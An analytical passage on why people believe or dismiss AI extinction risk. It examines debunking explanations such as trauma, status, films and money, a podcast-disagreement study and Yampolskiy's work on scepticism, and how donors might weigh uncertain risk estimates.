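Another reader thought the trauma story was too much like Bulverism. A second critic added that the story implies the people it describes can't tell whether they are wrong, and found it implausible that trauma would distort accomplished researchers' judgement on this subject but not on subjects where others can check their results. Valentine replied that the aim was to find signs that would show whether the story was true, and put the probability that AI risk is nothing but projection close to zero. That answers part of the charge,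 but the post also suggests that the danger is probably less dire than it always seems, and to support this Valentine needs evidence that trauma has raised people's estimates.

One commenter tried to defend the conclusion without appealing to trauma. On this account, predictions that something will destroy or save the world spread easily because the stakes are so large, and people have little feel for the difference between one in a million and zero, so they believe such predictions more than the evidence justifies. Valentine welcomed this version. The argument is more plausible because it assumes nothing unusual about anyone's infancy, and it also applies to people who expect AI to save the world. But it would apply to fear of nuclear war too, so we can't use it to tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

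Yet another commenter preferred a more ordinary motive. If the world is about to end, nobody has to do the dishes.

### What podcast guests accuse each other of

Similar explanations appear in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) examined 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists, executives and others talk for two or three hours. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one.

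On the subject of extinction, the models paired each of 26 optimistic conclusions with each of 43 pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest premise on which the two conflicted. When they compared the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, they traced the disagreement to whether people can control advanced AI at all. Across the 1,072 pairs that really disagreed, about 37% of these conflicts were about what causes what, and only about 1% were about moral values. (The pairs aren't independent, since they reuse the same 69 conclusions.)

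A revision from September 2026 extends the work to 1,943 conclusions, adds human checks and lists the arguments on each side. One speaker attributes talk of extinction to status anxiety, saying that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and so exaggerate the danger of machines that would be cleverer. Two speakers blame a century of stories about robot takeovers, and one calls belief in AI doom a religion-like error. On the other side, six speakers say that complacency, denial or motivated reasoning keeps people from taking the danger seriously.

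The catalogue shows which accusations people make, but not whether any of them is true. Truong, Puranam and Koçak say they make no claims about where speakers' differences come from. Their statistics do bear on one of the accusations, that commercial interests make people play down the risk. The odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion instead of a neutral one were about a third lower for technology executives than for academics, though the difference was only marginally significant. Executives were no more likely than academics to be optimistic. A mild commercial bias could produce this pattern, but it could also arise if people who think AI is dangerous tend to avoid running technology companies.

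### Yampolskiy on the roots of scepticism

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the most detailed attempt to explain disbelief in AI risk. Some of the causes he lists are gaps in knowledge. Many commentators have no training in AI safety, have never read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. AI researchers may know how to build systems without knowing how to make them safe, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

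The other causes are motives and biases. Researchers and executives depend on AI development for their salaries, reputations and stock options, and Yampolskiy compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. People tend to think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, and they interpret new information in ways that confirm what they already believe. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who says people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Some AI researchers dismiss any mention of AI risk because it reminds them of Hollywood, which Yampolskiy calls "Terminator-aversion".

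Yampolskiy thinks it is difficult for an intelligent person to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration examined the question alongside very worried people and stayed sceptical, so ignorance of the arguments doesn't seem to explain their view.

He is also inconsistent about whose agreement counts. He treats the consensus of the AI safety community as scientific, but when sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote. Because AI safety attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, its consensus is weaker evidence than the majority view among AI researchers.

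Yampolskiy admits that safety researchers have biases too, and that he would benefit if his field flourished. As a remedy, he proposes that juries of scientists from other fields evaluate the evidence. This is a good idea, although elsewhere in the paper he discounts the opinions of people without training in the subject.

Reluctance to accept strange conclusions is harder to classify as a bias. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of steps, any of which could fail. That is a reason for doubt, and it is sensible to apply it to every long speculative argument. But Bensinger's remark that academics prefer to sound respectable suggests that some people apply it only to conclusions that would embarrass them in front of colleagues, which is not a sensible rule.

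### The same motive, opposite beliefs

Several of these causes appear in explanations of both belief and disbelief:

| Cause | How it could lead people to fear AI | How it could lead people to dismiss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to clever people's status | They want to stop machines that would outdo them | They refuse to believe that such machines will exist |
| Films about killer robots | They come to expect a takeover | They assume that anyone who predicts one has confused films with reality |
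| Money and jobs | Safety researchers need a danger to work on | AI companies want to avoid regulation |
| Dread | Doom is an excuse to neglect smaller problems | The idea is too unpleasant to think about |

If wounded pride can make people either exaggerate the danger or deny it, then someone's wounded pride doesn't explain why they hold one view and not the other.

In an EA Forum exchange about the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, one commenter said that AI safety researchers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because their jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that this explanation was too easy to vary, since someone could reverse it to accuse AI developers of playing the risk down, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change. A third said that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers than AI safety.

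Better evidence could turn such a story into a real explanation. To test the story about money, a researcher could follow people as they change jobs. Suppose that people who join an AI company lower their estimate of the risk from 8% to 5% within a year, while similar people who turn down the same job offers stay at 8%. The new employees might have learned something reassuring about the company's systems. But if their estimates return to 8% after they leave and sell their shares, money is the more likely cause, because people usually remember what they learned in a job after they leave it. A critic could then estimate the bias at about three percentage points and correct for it. The same study could follow people who take jobs in AI safety.

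The other explanations need different tests. If films cause the fear, then people who grew up with stories about friendly robots should be less worried than people who grew up with *The Terminator*, even after both have read the same arguments. If trauma causes the fear, early hardship should predict people's estimates of AI risk better than it predicts their estimates of other dangers.

Yampolskiy cites research suggesting that attitudes to AI risk vary with personality and respond to the choice of words. Factors other than the evidence therefore probably influence people on both sides, but the research doesn't show how much, or which side they influence more.

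### When both sides are under suspicion

The two sets of debunking stories cancel out only if they are equally well supported and the opinions they discredit carried equal weight to begin with.

The student who heard about effective altruism by accident starts with odds of 1:9 and multiplies them by 3 for the arguments. Suppose she also knows a group of worried people, whose opinion multiplies her odds by 4, and a group of sceptics, whose opinion divides them by 4.

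| What the student believes about the two groups | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both are trustworthy (3 × 4 ÷ 4) | 3:9 | 25% |
| Bias explains most of the worry (3 × 1.2 ÷ 4) | 0.9:9 | 9% |
| Bias also explains some of the scepticism (3 × 1.2 ÷ 2) | 1.8:9 | 17% |
| Bias explains most of both (3 × 1.2 ÷ 1.2) | 3:9 | 25% |

Debunking only the worried group cuts her confidence from 25% to 9%, because she still gives the sceptics' opinion full weight. Discounting both groups equally returns her to 25%, which is what the arguments alone support. But if the sceptics' opinion had only halved her odds, she would have started at 40%, and discounting both groups to almost nothing would have lowered her confidence.

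The two biases may differ in size even if there is no evidence for either story, because one side may have stronger motives. If the student doesn't know which side that is, she should be less sure of her estimate, but she has no reason to move it in a particular direction.

### Staying undecided

Someone who distrusts both sides might prefer to have no opinion about the risk. That is possible in a discussion, but a fund with $100 million still has to spend the money or keep it. If the fund gives nothing to work on AI risk because the question is unsettled, it makes the same decision it would make if it were confident that the risk was low.

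Dividing the money equally isn't neutral either, because AI's share depends on how a fund lists its causes. A fund that gives equal shares to global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and then half of the last share to AI, spends about 17% on AI. If it lists AI as a fourth cause, it spends 25%, even though its evidence about AI is the same.

A fund could instead average the two sides' estimates, but the result depends on the kind of average. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Both averages give the two sides equal weight, but the difference of more than sixfold is enough to decide whether a donor who counts only people alive now should put AI safety or malaria nets first.

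Delaying while looking for better evidence often makes sense, and a student can choose skills useful in several fields. But if the danger is real, waiting loses time for safety work, and Yampolskiy may be right that making AI safe takes longer than building it.

### Choosing a default

People who can't decide between two sides usually fall back on a default, most often common sense, and many conclude from it that talk of AI wiping out humanity must be overblown. But while experience has corrected our common sense about familiar things like dogs and ladders, it hasn't done so for machines more capable than humans. It also isn't clear what the common-sense view is, since most American voters in the 2023 poll supported making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

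Another default is the base rate, meaning how often similar predictions have come true. Valentine's parents remember hearing in their youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation, and they later lived through the panics over the year 2000 and the Mayan calendar. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next prediction will come true as (successes + 1) ÷ (predictions + 2). This gives about 14% after five failures and no successes, and about 1% after 100 failures. The estimate for AI risk therefore depends on how many earlier predictions belong in the same category, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. For extinction in particular, the record would contain no successes however great the danger had been, because nobody would be left to record one.

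Yampolskiy treats precaution as the default, arguing that AI developers must show that their systems are safe and that nobody else should have to prove them dangerous. He also quotes a version of the precautionary principle that calls for preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm even when the harm is unlikely. It is reasonable to demand precaution from a company that wants to release a product, since the company profits and other people bear much of the risk.

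Precaution is less helpful for ranking causes. Pandemics and nuclear war could also do irreversible harm, so a donor who can't afford to guard against everything still has to compare probabilities. Precaution can also count against delaying AI. Five of the podcast guests argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If they might be right, going without it is dangerous too. Yampolskiy suggests elsewhere that even the tiniest probability counts heavily when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. But infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so this reasoning gives the same value to every project with any chance of saving the universe.

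A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets also can't avoid irreversible harm by being cautious. If the money goes to AI safety, some children whom nets would have saved will die of malaria.
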